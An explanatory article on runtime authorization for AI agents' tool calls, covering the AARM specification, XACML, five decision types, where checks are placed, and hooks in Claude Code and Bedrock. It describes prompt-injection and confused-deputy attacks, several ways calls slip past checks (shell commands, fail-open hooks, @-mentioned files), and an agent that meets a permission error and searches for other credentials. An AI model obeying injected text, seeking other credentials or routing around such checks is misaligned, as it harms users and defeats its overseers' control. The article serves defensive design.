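# Runtime authorization for AI agents: allowing, denying, modifying, escalating and deferring actions

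## How an AI agent's action is authorized before it runs

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions. It acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to outside systems. Each call names an operation and its parameters, such as sending an email with a given text to a given address. Runtime authorization is the check that a separate system runs on each call before it takes effect. The simplest systems only allow or deny the call. More elaborate ones can also change it, hold it for a person's approval, or suspend it until more information is available.

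The check has to come first because many tool calls, such as sending an email or making a payment, are hard or impossible to undo. Herman Errico (2026) writes in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, a specification for runtime authorization systems, that agents make hundreds of tool calls a minute, far more than a person could review as they happen. Tools that search logs for suspicious events can help explain the damage, but only after the call has run.

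### The path of one tool call

Errico traces a routine office request in which a user asks an assistant to summarize third-quarter sales and email the report to the leadership team. The agent's orchestration layer (the model together with the prompts, memory and control code around it) splits the request into smaller tasks, queries a database and prepares an email. In the version Errico works out in detail, the agent has instead queried customer records and proposes sending an email with the subject "Customer Data" to an address at an outside company.

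The call does not go straight to the mail server. An enforcement point, the component that intercepts tool calls, stops it and sends a description of it to a decision point, the component that evaluates the call against policy and returns a decision. Errico writes the description as a tuple:

a = (t, op, p, id, ctx, ts)

Here t is the tool (email), op is the operation (send), p is the parameters (recipient, subject, body), id is the identities behind the call, ctx is the session context and ts is the time. The session context is the information the system has about the session so far: the user's request, earlier actions, data read and results returned. In the example, it contains the request for a sales summary, the query on customer records, and a label showing that the agent has read personal data.

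A policy is then a function from the action and the context, C, to one of five answers:

π : (a, C) → {ALLOW, DENY, MODIFY, STEP_UP, DEFER}

Each rule in the policy has a condition, a decision, and a priority number that settles conflicts between matching rules. The relevant rule in the example applies when the tool is email, the recipient is outside the company's own domains, and the session context contains personal data. All three conditions hold, so the decision point returns a denial and the enforcement point blocks the call before it reaches the mail server.

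Had the call run, it would have produced an output, which goes back to the agent, and an effect, which is the change in the outside world. The system adds each action and its output to the context before it judges the next one:

Cₙ = Cₙ₋₁ ∪ {aₙ, oₙ, δₙ}

where oₙ is the output and δₙ stands for signals that the system derives, such as the sensitivity of the data or an estimate of how far the agent has strayed from the original request. This is how a database query can change the answer to an email several steps later. The system also writes a receipt, a signed record of the action, the decision, the reason and the outcome.

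The rule in this example stops the email only because the customer records were labelled as personal data. Without the label, the rule would not match and the email might be sent. The rule would also block a harmless note to a supplier later in the same session, because it checks whether the session has touched personal data, not whether the email contains any. Blocking harmless actions like this is one reason to want options besides allowing or denying an action.

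### Who is asking, what they may do, and whether this call may run

People often run three questions together under the word "authorization".

Authentication establishes who is requesting an action. For an agent, that identity has several layers. Errico's example records three: the employee the agent is acting for, the service account whose credentials it uses, and the specific agent session. A fourth layer is the role and privileges each identity has at the time of the action.

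Standing permission defines what an identity may do in general. An administrator usually grants it in advance, based on role or another attribute, and often grants too much. Errico describes a calendar tool that needs only calendar access but holds administrator rights over a company's entire office suite. Anyone who gains control of the agent then also gains access to the mail and files.

Runtime authorization decides whether a particular call may run now. In the customer-data example, the first two checks succeed because the employee is who she claims to be and is allowed to read customer records and write to partners. The harm comes from writing to partners immediately after reading customer records, in a session that began with a request for an internal sales summary. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AARM*, an essay from an industry non-profit, makes the same distinction between having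 access and taking an action that is appropriate in its context.

Context can also justify allowing an action that a policy might refuse by default, such as deleting database records. If the user has just asked the agent to clean up yesterday's test data, and the records belong to that user, refusing would block legitimate work without protecting anyone.

### The five decisions

The five answers have these meanings:

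- Allow: the call runs unchanged.
- Deny: the call does not run and has no effect.
- Modify: the call runs with parameters or permissions that the authorization system has changed, for instance with an outside recipient removed.
- Step-up: the system holds the call until an authorized person, the approver, approves it.
- Defer: the system suspends the call because it lacks what it needs to decide.

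In web login, "step-up" has a different meaning. It refers to asking a user for stronger authentication, such as a second factor, and involves no approver. Some designs use "defer" for human approval, which Errico calls step-up. The two decisions are similar even in Errico's scheme, where a deferred call may go to a person if nothing else resolves it, but the system steps up a call when it needs someone's consent and defers one when it needs more information. Errico's example of deferral is an agent that starts replacing credentials outside the usual maintenance window, after an ambiguous request and with no earlier actions that would explain it.

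### Why the check sits outside the model

A simpler design would put the check in the model itself, by instructing it never to mail customer data to outsiders. Designers put the check elsewhere because of two kinds of attack. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads, and the model follows them instead of the user's wishes. The text can be a chat message, or a document, web page or tool output that the user never looks at. In one of Errico's examples, a PDF contains a hidden instruction to send the agent's summary, including personal data, to the attacker. In the confused deputy problem, which Errico dates to 1988, someone without authority tricks a program that has it into using it for them. For example, an attacker might plant an error message that recommends deleting a database table to repair an index. An agent with write access could then delete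 the table using valid credentials and permissions, even though the command serves the attacker.

Both attacks work through the text the model reads, so a safeguard that consists of more text for the same model is vulnerable to them too. Errico concludes that a security design should treat the model and the orchestration layer as potentially compromised. The check therefore runs after the agent has chosen an action and before the action executes, when there is a concrete request to inspect. A rule that compares a recipient's address with a list of company domains gives the same result regardless of what led the agent to choose that address.

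This protection is probably weaker where the decision point has to interpret free text, such as when it judges whether a call fits the user's original request. The session context includes tool outputs, which Errico lists among the untrusted inputs. With the check outside the model, the model no longer decides whether the check happens, but the check may still read untrustworthy text.

### Access control was never purely binary

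The terms "enforcement point" and "decision point" predate AI agents. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), a standard for writing access policies whose first version dates from 2003, takes both from joint work by two networking standards groups, published in 2001. In XACML, the enforcement point guards a resource and sends each request to the decision point. The decision point evaluates the request using attributes, which are facts about the person asking, the resource, the action and the environment, and can request more attributes if needed.

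The decision point then returns one of four results. What happens next depends on how the enforcement point treats the two results that are neither a yes nor a no, and OASIS defines three variants. Leaving aside any conditions attached to the result, they behave as follows:

| Result | Meaning | Base | Deny-biased | Permit-biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | The policy permits the request | Permits | Permits | Permits |
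| Deny | The policy denies the request | Denies | Denies | Denies |
| Indeterminate | The decision point cannot evaluate the request, for example because an attribute is missing or the network failed | Undefined | Denies | Permits |
| NotApplicable | No policy covers the request | Undefined | Denies | Permits |

OASIS warns that some web servers treat NotApplicable as permission. This bias is risky because a web address can be spelled in several equivalent ways, so a request with an unexpected spelling may match no policy and gain access by default.

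An Indeterminate decision comes close to deferral when the cause is a missing attribute. The decision point may list the attributes it needs, and the enforcement point may add them and resubmit the request. OASIS prohibits the decision point from asking again for an attribute that the original request supplied, so that the exchange eventually ends. The standard does not require the enforcement point to keep the original request waiting in the meantime. A deny-biased enforcement point refuses access and may try again.

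XACML also lets a policy attach obligations, which are operations that the enforcement point must carry out along with the decision. In one of OASIS's examples, a physician may write to a patient's medical record provided that the patient receives an email about it. When a permit carries an obligation, the enforcement point may grant access only if it understands the obligation and can and will fulfil it, so the physician cannot write to the record if the email cannot be sent. Policies can also attach "advice", which the enforcement point may ignore.

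A permit in XACML could already come with conditions, and a decision point could report that it was unable to reach a decision. The standard also mentions high-value financial transactions that need approval from more than one person. But none of the four results returns an altered request or puts a request on hold for an approver. A policy writer could express either as an obligation, but version 3.0 defines no standard obligations, so the policy writer and the operator of the enforcement point have to agree privately on what each one means. OASIS's draft successor to the standard keeps the same four results and attaches "notices" to them.

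Errico objects that traditional access control judges each action in isolation and keeps no history of the session. That is a fair description of such systems by themselves, but it overstates the limits of policy languages. XACML lets users define new attributes and categories, so a policy could test whether a session has read personal data if another component kept the record and supplied the answer. Errico accepts existing policy engines as the evaluating part of an AARM system. Most of what he adds is outside the engine: the interception of every call, the accumulated context, the handling of held calls and the receipts.

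### AARM and its status

Errico released AARM as a preprint in February 2026, describing himself as an independent researcher. He announced its donation on 30 April in *Vanta donates AARM to the Cloud Security Alliance* (Errico, 2026) and continues to lead the technical work. In the same post, he writes that the name came from product research at Vanta, which sells compliance software. Virtualization Review's *CSAI Foundation Expands Agentic AI Security Push* (2026) names the recipient as the CSAI Foundation, the Alliance's non-profit for AI security, while Errico writes that the Alliance and the foundation share stewardship. Errico is the preprint's only named author, but the project's website attributes the text to a technical working group at the Cloud Security Alliance.

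*Autonomous Action Runtime Management* (Errico, 2026) describes version 1.0, the current version of the AARM specification, as stable. It sets out nine requirements, six of them mandatory, including the ability to return all five decisions. A planned second version would add requirements for several agents working together and guidance for long tasks. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) Working Group* page lists Errico as one of four co-chairs and describes the specification as one the group is still developing. Vendors can seek recognition that their platforms conform to the specification. Airia (2026), a vendor with this recognition, reported that fewer than ten platforms had it in August 2026.

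AARM is a specification that sets out what a system must do and leaves implementation to others. The four contributions Errico claims in the preprint are a threat model, a way of evaluating actions in context, four possible architectures and the conformance requirements. Where he pairs an attack with a "mitigation", as he does for prompt injection, he is arguing about how a correct implementation would behave. He reports no experiment, so the preprint does not measure how many attacks the rules would stop or how much legitimate work they would block.

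## Choosing which decisions the system can return

Whether an organization needs all five of AARM's decisions depends on what its agents do. Suppose, as an invented example, that an online shop runs a support agent that can issue refunds, export customer records and edit accounts. In one day the agent proposes these calls:

- A $40 refund for a mug that arrived broken. The order is real and the sum is small, so the system allows it.
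- An export of 12,000 full customer records, for a report that needs three columns. The system modifies the request so that it returns only those columns.
- A $2,400 refund. It may well be justified, but the shop wants a manager to agree to refunds of this size, so the system steps it up.
- A change of payout account, the bank account into which the shop pays a customer's refunds, while a check on who owns the new account is pending. The system defers the change until the result arrives.
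- Deletion of the ledger, the shop's record of every payment. The system denies it, whatever reason the agent gives.

A system that can only allow or deny can handle the $40 refund and the ledger, but neither decision works well for the other three cases. Allowing the export gives the agent thousands of addresses and phone numbers that the report does not need, and denying it means nobody gets the report.

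### What a yes or no gets wrong

Critics of conventional authorization say that it uses too little information and can return too few kinds of decision. These are separate problems that need different fixes.

A sequence of permitted calls, such as the customer-data email, can cause harm when the system considers too little context for each decision. Errico also describes an example without an attacker, in which a user asks for help preparing for a client meeting. The agent looks up the client's account, reads the client's emails, notices a remark about a competitor's prices, and searches for data on the competitor. Each step follows plausibly from the one before, and the agent ends up opening confidential strategy documents.

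The opposite mistake is to block an agent from deleting test data when the user asked it to. A decision point with access to the session history can correct both mistakes while returning only allow or deny. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists five shortcomings of existing policy engines, and four concern what the engines take into account. The engines evaluate single requests rather than plans, recognize one requester rather than a chain of delegation, cannot express that a delegate has less authority than the delegator, and store no session history. The fifth, Boolean output, concerns the decisions they can return.

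The export and the payout change are the stronger cases for a longer list of decisions. The decision point may have all the relevant information about the export, and both "allow" and "deny" may still be wrong because the acceptable action is smaller than the one the agent proposed. With the payout change, the fact needed to decide does not exist yet. Denying the change would be safe, but the customer would have to ask again tomorrow.

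A longer list of decisions also helps when context gives the system only a degree of suspicion. Errico suggests scoring how far an agent's current action has strayed from the original request. In the meeting example, the score would probably rise gradually, with no obvious place to draw a line. A system that can only allow or deny needs a single cutoff. A low cutoff would stop agents that are merely thorough, while a high one would let the agent reach the strategy documents. If the system can also escalate, it can send the doubtful middle range to a person. Errico prescribes no cutoff and reports no data on how well such a score distinguishes straying from thorough work, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

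### AARM's four categories of action

Errico sorts actions into four categories by how far the session context may change the decision of static policy, the rules that evaluate each call without its history. Ordinary calls, for which context adds nothing, are separate from these four.

| Category | Static policy | Session context | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | A hard limit | Ignored | Deny |
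| Context-dependent deny | Allows | Conflicts with the user's request | Deny |
| Context-dependent allow | Denies | Fits the user's request | Step-up or allow |
| Context-dependent defer | Allows or denies | Insufficient, ambiguous or conflicting | Defer |
| Ordinary call | Allows or denies | Nothing to change the answer | As static policy |

The shop's ledger belongs in the forbidden category. The system ignores context for forbidden actions, so a persuasive story about an urgent order from the chief executive cannot change the decision. The drawback is that no approver can make an exception either. Errico leaves it to the organization to classify some actions, such as deleting a database table, as forbidden or context-dependent.

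If a customer asked about one order and the agent tried to read every order in the database, a context-dependent denial would apply. The agent has permission to read orders, but the request doesn't call for reading that many. In the context-dependent allow category, the system's confidence determines whether the call runs immediately or goes to a person first. For example, a call to delete test data might run immediately if the records clearly belong to the user, but wait for approval if their ownership is less clear.

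The payout change fits the defer category, but two of the shop's other calls fit the scheme less well. No category leads to modify. Errico lets a policy return modify, together with a function f that turns the proposed action a into a new action a′, but the categories sort calls by whether they suit the context, not by whether a smaller call would do. The $2,400 refund counts as a context-dependent allow only if the shop denies large refunds by default. Even then, a call in that category runs without anyone's approval if the context fits well enough, whereas the shop wants a manager to see every refund of that size, even when the context fits perfectly. The shop would have to write the approval rule directly. The categories are therefore a useful guide to when context should matter, but they are not a full procedure for choosing a decision.

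### Six published sets of decisions

Other designs return different sets of decisions. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes an authorization layer with three outcomes: permit, defer and deny. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) also has three, called effects. *Authorization and Governance for AI Agents* (ashwinijwaghmare7, 2026), a proof of concept on Microsoft's Security Community Blog, has four. *The Agent Execution Protocol (AEP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), an Internet-Draft (a working document, not a standard), proposes three. Tallam's six "interruption primitives" do not include allow or deny.

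| Design | Run or refuse | Change the request | Ask a person | Wait for information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AARM, by Errico | Allow, deny | Modify | Step-up | Defer |
| Faramesh, by Fatmi | Permit, deny | None | Defer | None |
| Five-Plane, by Tallam | No interruption, endless pause | Narrow, modify | Escalate | Pause, defer |
| Microsoft blog, by ashwinijwaghmare7 | Allow, deny | Mask | Require approval | None |
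| UPA, by Raghav and colleagues | Allow, deny | Allow, with a duty to redact | Approve | None |
| AEP, by Sato | Permit, deny | None | Pending human decision | None |

All six designs can ask a person for approval. Four can change a request, and only AARM and Five-Plane can hold a call until more information arrives. The sample is small, and the designs are not fully independent, since Raghav and colleagues discuss Tallam's architecture in their paper. Still, the pattern suggests that most designers add approval first and that deferral is the least common addition.

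The table includes both meanings of "defer". A deferred action waits for human approval in Faramesh and for missing information in AARM. If a shop copied its rules from one system to the other, some actions would wait for the wrong thing. Under Faramesh, the deferred payout change would go to a manager, who probably has no more information than the system does about who owns the bank account. Under AARM, the deferred $2,400 refund would wait for information that isn't missing, and the system would deny it when the time limit ran out unless it passed the call to a person.

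Tallam's six primitives are:

- Pause: suspend the agent until a condition resolves, for instance while the system rechecks the agent's delegated authority.
- Escalate: send the decision to a higher authority, which may be a person, an agent with more authority or an outside workflow, and wait for the reply.
- Narrow: let the agent continue with fewer permissions.
- Modify: rewrite the agent's plan, arguments, search query or the tool's response, for instance by replacing a sensitive identifier with a token that stands for it.
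- Defer: hold the action until a stated condition is true, and decide again if a deadline passes first.
- Rollback: return the agent to an earlier checkpoint and run compensating actions for effects that have already occurred.

The list is long partly because Tallam's system can step in at seven points, from forming a plan to writing the audit record. It also separates changing permissions from changing parameters. To trim the shop's export, "modify" would rewrite the query to select only three columns, while "narrow" would remove the agent's right to read the others. Narrowing would also stop the agent from fetching the remaining columns with a second query while the restriction lasts. In AARM, the modify decision changes parameters, and Errico puts limited credentials in a separate, optional requirement.

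Pause and defer are hard to tell apart. By Tallam's definitions, a pause may have a timeout, after which execution resumes. A deferral always has a deadline and leads to a new decision. If a pause on the payout change expired before the ownership check finished, the change would go ahead unless a later check caught it.

Rollback repairs an effect after it has happened, so it cannot replace a check beforehand. Tallam acknowledges that an email cannot be unsent and asks for explicit authorization of actions that have no remedy.

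In this scheme, an endless pause serves as a denial. Tallam claims that a system is observationally equivalent to a Boolean one if it can only allow an action or pause it indefinitely at the moment the action takes effect. This is true outside the system, where neither a denied action nor an endlessly paused one has any effect. It is less true for the agent, which can tell the customer or try something permitted after a denial but can only wait during an endless pause. An implementer would do better to return an explicit denial.

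Raghav and colleagues get a similar result with fewer decisions. Their policy evaluation returns a decision and a set of obligations, much as XACML does. In their example, an employee asks for a summary of an uploaded contract, and the system returns an allow with two obligations, one to redact personal details and the other to redact passwords and similar secrets. If a mandatory obligation cannot be completed, the request fails and does not run. A system can therefore change requests without a "modify" decision, so the number of decisions depends partly on whether changes are represented as decisions or as obligations.

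Bookkeeping affects which combinations a policy can express. The shop might want to trim the export and have a manager approve the trimmed version. An AARM policy returns one decision per evaluation, so the system would have to modify the call and then evaluate it again. Tallam lets a human approver respond to an escalation by narrowing the action. Raghav and colleagues specify that obligations attached to a decision run only for an allow, which limits what would otherwise seem a natural way to express both at once. For an approval, they say that execution waits for the approval workflow and then continues.

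### The objection that two values suffice

A sceptic can reply that every extra decision is a denial in disguise. Modify is a denial followed by a narrower request. Step-up is a denial that lasts until the context contains an approval, and defer is a denial that lasts until the context contains some other fact. With β as a policy that returns only allow or deny, and f, a and C as in Errico's notation, the argument runs:

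- Modify: β(a, C) = deny, but β(f(a), C) = allow
- Step-up: β(a, C) = deny, but β(a, C ∪ {approval}) = allow
- Defer: β(a, C) = deny, but β(a, C ∪ {missing fact}) = allow

The binary policy blocks the full export, the unapproved refund and the unchecked payout change as reliably as a policy with five possible decisions, so it is just as safe in these cases. It can also allow the acceptable versions later. Tallam's claim that Boolean systems cannot express the richer outcomes is therefore too strong if it means that they cannot produce the same effects in the world.

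The equations, however, leave out the work of writing the narrower request, finding the manager, noticing that the ownership check has finished, and submitting the call again. The authorization layer is responsible for this work in a five-decision system, but in a two-decision system the agent or its surrounding application code has to do it.

Sato's protocol shows how much a careful version of the second arrangement requires. Each denial includes a field listing what would change the result. An agent that tries again must cite the denial and declare what has changed since. The enforcement component must reject vague declarations such as "retrying", count earlier denials of the same action, and log any agent that repeats the same declaration in more than three consecutive retries. When the denials reach a set number, the session stalls and waits for human direction.

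Even so, when a person has to decide, Sato pauses the session instead of relying on denial and retry. The protocol's policy engine only permits or denies, but a denial can carry a flag that sends the matter to a human. The session then enters a pending state in which the agent may not submit further requests. The best form of the sceptic's position is probably to keep the policy engine binary and let a layer around it turn certain denials into held calls. Sceptics who take this position concede that the system as a whole needs a third decision.

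### What goes missing when application code fills the gap

If the system denies a request and leaves the agent to work out an acceptable one, the result depends on how the agent reacts to refusal. One of Errico's examples of drift is an agent that meets a permission error and starts looking for other credentials instead of reporting the problem. An agent that receives a bare denial for the 12,000-record export might ask for only the three columns, but it might also give up or split the export into twelve smaller ones. The system can avoid this uncertainty by modifying the request itself.

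A more informative denial helps manipulated agents as well as honest ones. In Sato's design, the denial points to items in the agent's declaration of its reasons that, if changed, would produce a permit. A retry can pass the specificity test by naming one of those items, even if the declaration is false. Sato also writes that the policy engine does not evaluate the declaration's content, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that changing it would change the result. It is safer to tell an agent about conditions that it cannot satisfy by writing text. The protocol handles human decisions this way, since a pending session resumes only with a valid signature from a registered person.

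Logs also become less useful if the system records every outcome other than "allow" as a denial, because an attempt to delete the ledger then looks the same as a refund waiting for a manager. The Microsoft blog post recommends watching denials, unusual approval rates and repeated policy mismatches for signs of prompt injection or badly configured agents. Those signs are harder to spot when many of the logged denials are routine requests still waiting for a decision.

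In the blog post's example, a finance agent has the technical access to create a purchase order for 70,000, but the order exceeds the requester's limit. If many agents each contain their own code for such cases, somebody has to find and update every copy when the limit changes. With a central policy store, one change applies to every agent. Errico makes a related complaint that providers of existing tools usually build their own approval features, so an organization has no single view of them.

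Fatmi goes further and argues that authorization left to ad hoc application logic fails "structurally", because it cannot guarantee that nothing bypasses the check, that identical actions receive identical answers, or that errors lead to refusal. This is a plausible warning about what tends to happen, but Fatmi tested only Faramesh and did not compare it with an application-level alternative, so the tests do not show that careful application code must fail.

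Application code still has to carry out the decision, even when the system can return more than allow or deny. In the Microsoft example, the authorization service returns its decision to the agent's workflow, which then calls the tool, stops, or starts an approval. A mistake in that workflow code could run a purchase order that should have gone to a manager first. The post also warns against leaving any path through the workflow that reaches the tool without the check.

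### What the extra decisions cost

Tallam concedes that a system with a larger set of decisions is harder to implement and operate than a Boolean one, and demands more of the surrounding software. Much of this comes from held calls. The system has to store them, set deadlines, and handle whatever else the agent does in the meantime, none of which is necessary when every call is immediately allowed or denied. Errico requires the system to limit the number of deferred actions in a session and deny any beyond that limit, because otherwise they could accumulate indefinitely.

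Duplicate requests also complicate deferral. If an agent submits the same refund several times while a manager is deciding, one approval must not produce several payments. Fatmi tested part of this problem by having 500 concurrent requests wait on a single deferred action. After the approval arrived, all 500 received the same decision, half within 2.1 milliseconds and 95 percent within 8.4. The test ran on one developer workstation, so it shows that the problem is manageable at a small scale but provides little evidence about large deployments.

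Supporting more decisions also creates more conflicts for policy authors to resolve. If the system can only allow or deny, rules can conflict in only one way, and "deny wins" resolves it. With five decisions, ten pairs can conflict, and the author needs an order of precedence that covers them all. Every agent or application that receives the decisions must also handle each of them correctly.

Adding decisions can also increase the burden on people. Errico warns that too many requests for approval or for help with deferred calls make a system unusable, while too few leave gaps, and acknowledges that adding deferral makes this balance harder to strike. An extra decision can make the burden worse by giving policy authors an easy way to avoid making up their minds. A cautious-looking rule that defers whenever its author was unsure may leave somebody to resolve each case by hand.

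None of the six designs comes with a test of whether a longer list of decisions prevents more harm or allows more legitimate work than a shorter one. Tallam argues that the six primitives cover every decision an agent governance system needs, but acknowledges that the argument is not a formal proof. Designers therefore have to choose based on the calls their system will handle. A decision beyond allow and deny is worth adding when both would be wrong for some calls and something exists that can complete the new decision. Step-up needs an approver who will answer in time, and modify needs a reliable way to produce the smaller request.

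AARM requires vendors to support all five decisions, but their customers do not have to write rules that use them all. The shop has good reason to defer payout changes because the ownership check will return a definite answer. Without this check, a deferred change would wait until it timed out or a person took it over, and the shop would do better to choose denial or step-up from the start.

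## Placing the check and returning its answer to the agent

A decision can only affect calls that reach the enforcement point. Errico describes four places to put the enforcement point: a gateway on the network between the agent and its tools, code inside the agent's own framework, a monitor in the operating system's kernel, and a hook supplied by the agent's vendor. A hook is a point where a program runs someone else's code before continuing.

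Where an organization can place the check depends largely on what it controls. A gateway requires control of the network, framework code requires control of the agent's source, and a kernel monitor requires control of the machine. A company that uses a hosted agent such as ChatGPT controls none of these and depends on the vendor for the check.

| Placement | What it can inspect | How calls miss it | Decisions it can support |
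|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol gateway | Tool names, parameters and results, and the user's request if the application passes it on | The agent uses a route outside the protocol, such as a shell command | All five, but less reliably when the decision depends on what the user wanted |
| Code in the framework | The user's request, conversation, memory, parameters and results | A developer adds a tool or code path without the check | All five |
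| Kernel monitor | System calls, such as opening a file or a network connection | The tool runs on an unmonitored machine, or an attacker exploits the kernel | Allow and deny, by fixed rules |
| Vendor hook | Whatever the vendor passes to it | The vendor leaves some tools without a hook | Whatever the vendor enforces (AARM requires all five) |

Errico rates the placements on his categories of action and on deferral, but not on modification. The table's entries on modification are based on the assumption that a placement can modify a call if it can read and replace the call's parameters.

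### What each placement can judge

A gateway is a proxy server that uses the same protocol as the tools, such as the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. The agent's owner only has to change the address the agent sends its calls to. The gateway receives each call in structured form, so it can read the amount of a refund or the recipient of an email. If the gateway goes down, the calls fail. Network rules can force all protocol traffic through it, but it still misses local file access, shell commands and direct database connections.

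The gateway also lacks the user's original request, so it cannot tell whether a call is excessive. Reading every order in the online shop's database is excessive if a customer asked about one order, but routine if the owner asked for an annual report. Errico recommends passing the request to the gateway when the session starts. He also suggests two alternatives: inferring the purpose from the pattern of calls, or connecting the gateway to other sources of context in the application. It is safest if the application itself sends the user's words before the model reads any documents or tool outputs, because a manipulated model could misstate them.

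Code inside the framework avoids this problem because it runs where the request arrives. It can also look up missing facts for a deferred call, which reduces the need to involve a person. Its main weakness is that it can miss some of the ways an agent could take an action. Anthropic gives an example of a callback that stops an agent from changing a `.env` file, where developers often keep passwords, but attaches it only to the tools for writing and editing files. If the agent also has a shell tool, a shell command could change the same file without triggering the callback.

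This placement is also hard to reconcile with Errico's own threat model, which treats the orchestration layer as potentially compromised. Planted text cannot rewrite the checking code by itself, but an agent that can edit files on the same machine may be able to. An attacker may also have influenced some of the extra context available there, such as the agent's memory.

A kernel monitor is the hardest to bypass. Errico's version uses eBPF, a way of running small programs inside the Linux kernel, to intercept the system calls that every program must make to open a file, connect to another machine or start a process. But these calls reveal little about what the agent is doing. The shop's agent opens the same kind of encrypted connection to the same payment provider whether it is refunding $40 or $2,400, so the monitor can only block both or neither. It also has no record of what the customer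 asked for or what the agent has already read. It can still use fixed rules to deny connections to a known malicious address, or writes to the ledger if the ledger is a local file. Errico therefore says that a kernel monitor on its own cannot conform to AARM, and recommends it as a backstop.

With a vendor hook, the customer writes the policy and the vendor enforces it. Errico requires the vendor to run the hook before the tool has any effect and wait for the answer. The vendor must also pass the hook at least the tool, the operation, the parameters, and the identities of the user and session. The customer still has to trust that every tool call goes through the hook. If the vendor offers no hook, the customer can check calls at the tools it owns. The shop could check refunds at its own payment service, but not emails that the agent sends through the vendor's mail tool.

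Tools can also refuse calls that have missed the check. In Faramesh, the authorization layer issues a signed permit for one exact action, and the component that executes actions rejects any call without a valid permit. Fatmi reports that 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly and 10,000 attempts through a different client library all failed. The same tests measured coverage, defined as one minus the share of attempts that executed without a valid permit, at 0.9993 in normal operation. Taken literally, this means about seven in 10,000 attempts ran without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes the gap to deliberate faults and malformed requests in the test, so the measure may count attempts that the system blocked. Enforcing permits this way requires control over the component that executes the calls.

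### How long the check takes

Fatmi measured an end-to-end decision time of 2.24 milliseconds at the median and 9.61 milliseconds at the 95th percentile, with 256 policies on one Apple M1 workstation. The total covers three steps:

| Step | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Putting the request into a standard form | 0.42 ms | 1.70 ms |
| Evaluating it against policy | 0.94 ms | 4.35 ms |
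| Recording the decision | 0.71 ms | 3.18 ms |

A single worker sustained 7,800 actions a minute. If a busy agent makes a few hundred calls a minute, one worker could serve perhaps a few dozen such agents.

These are Fatmi's measurements of Faramesh, Fatmi's own system, and they exclude any model call, any wait for a person, and any network trip to a decision point on another machine. Excluding model calls matters most for AARM, because Errico's drift score compares each action with the original request using embeddings, which are numerical representations of text produced by a model. Faramesh is designed not to judge intent. A system that computes such a score for every call would probably be slower. Errico rates the delay as very low for a kernel monitor, low for framework code, and medium for gateways and vendor hooks, but reports no measurements. A few milliseconds are unlikely to matter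 for an agent that already waits for a language model to choose each action.

### A deployed hook: Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands for a developer. Anthropic documents a hook called PreToolUse, which runs after the model has written a call's parameters and before the call executes. The hook can be a script, a web service, a tool or a prompt to a model. It can return four decisions:

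- `allow` lets the call run without the usual permission prompt in most cases. Claude Code still applies any separate rules that deny the call or require confirmation.
- `deny` blocks the call.
- `ask` prompts the user to confirm the call.
- `defer` ends the agent's turn, so that the program running Claude Code can resume the call later.

The hook can also rewrite the call's input through `updatedInput`, a field separate from the decision. The new input replaces the old one entirely, so a hook that changes one parameter must also return the unchanged ones. Because the field is separate, the hook can rewrite a call and return `ask` at the same time, and the user then sees the rewritten version. An AARM system would need two evaluations to do the same.

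Claude Code therefore has some version of all five AARM decisions, but two of them are narrower than in the specification. `ask` goes to whoever is running the agent, who may not be the right approver. The shop, for example, wants a manager to approve large refunds. `defer` works only in non-interactive mode, where another program runs Claude Code, and only when the model makes a single tool call in that turn. If the model makes several calls at once, Claude Code ignores the deferral with a warning and sends the call through its normal permission process, so a rule that relies on `defer` could fail to hold a payout change.

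The default behaviour after an error is a more serious risk. If the hook's script crashes, times out or does not exist, the call usually continues as though the hook had made no decision. A mistyped file path can therefore switch off a policy, although Claude Code displays an error notice. Even exit code 1, the conventional signal of failure, does not block the call unless the script also prints a valid decision to deny it. Since version 2.1.295, an administrator can set `onFailure` to `block`, which makes script and web-service hooks fail closed.

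Errico's text is inconsistent about such defaults. It requires vendors to offer blocking on timeout as an option, which suggests that another default is acceptable. It also allows framework code to fail open, though it advises against this. But its first conformance requirement prohibits any fail-open mode that bypasses policy evaluation. Anyone who uses a hook to enforce policy should set it to block on failure and test that it does by removing the script.

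Even a working hook misses some activity. Anthropic explains that when a user mentions a file with the @ sign, Claude Code inserts the file's contents into the prompt without a tool call, so a hook on the file-reading tool does not run. On Windows, the agent may run shell commands through a PowerShell tool, and a hook that matches only the Bash tool will miss them. Hooks can also have a filter that limits them to certain commands, but Anthropic describes this filter as best-effort and recommends Claude Code's built-in permission rules for a firm limit.

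### A different division of work: Amazon Bedrock Agents

AWS's guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* describes two controls built into its Bedrock Agents framework. User confirmation pauses the agent before it runs a chosen function and sends the function's name and parameters to the application, which asks the user for a yes or no. Return of control passes the whole call to the application, which can validate it, change its parameters, show it to a user or reject it.

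| AARM decision | Claude Code's PreToolUse hook | Bedrock Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | `allow` | The application accepts the call |
| Deny | `deny` | The user says no, or the application rejects the call |
| Modify | `updatedInput` | The application changes the parameters under return of control |
| Step-up | `ask` | User confirmation |
| Defer | `defer`, in non-interactive mode | No separate option |

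Claude Code asks outside code for a decision and enforces it. Under return of control, Bedrock Agents leaves both steps to the application. This gives developers more freedom, but they have to write the timeouts and escalation themselves. Return of control applies to every action in a configured group. If the shop put refunds and order lookups in the same group, its application would have to handle every lookup as well.

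AWS warns against letting a language model that has read untrusted content classify the risk of a request, because the content could lead the model to report a low risk. AWS recommends fixed rules as the final authority. The same concern applies to Claude Code hooks that consist of a prompt to a model.

### Using a denial to plan again

Once the system has decided, the agent needs to know enough to continue. Claude Code sends the hook's stated reason to different places depending on the decision:

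| Decision | Where the reason goes | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| `allow` | A debug log | The tool runs and the model receives its result |
| `deny` | The model | The model can choose another action |
| `ask` | The user, in the permission prompt | The call runs if the user confirms it |
| `defer` | A debug log | The turn ends, and the hook checks the same call again when the session resumes |

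If `ask` comes up in an unattended run and nobody can answer, Claude Code denies the call and gives the model the reason. Designers choose separately whether to tell an agent that the system has changed its request.

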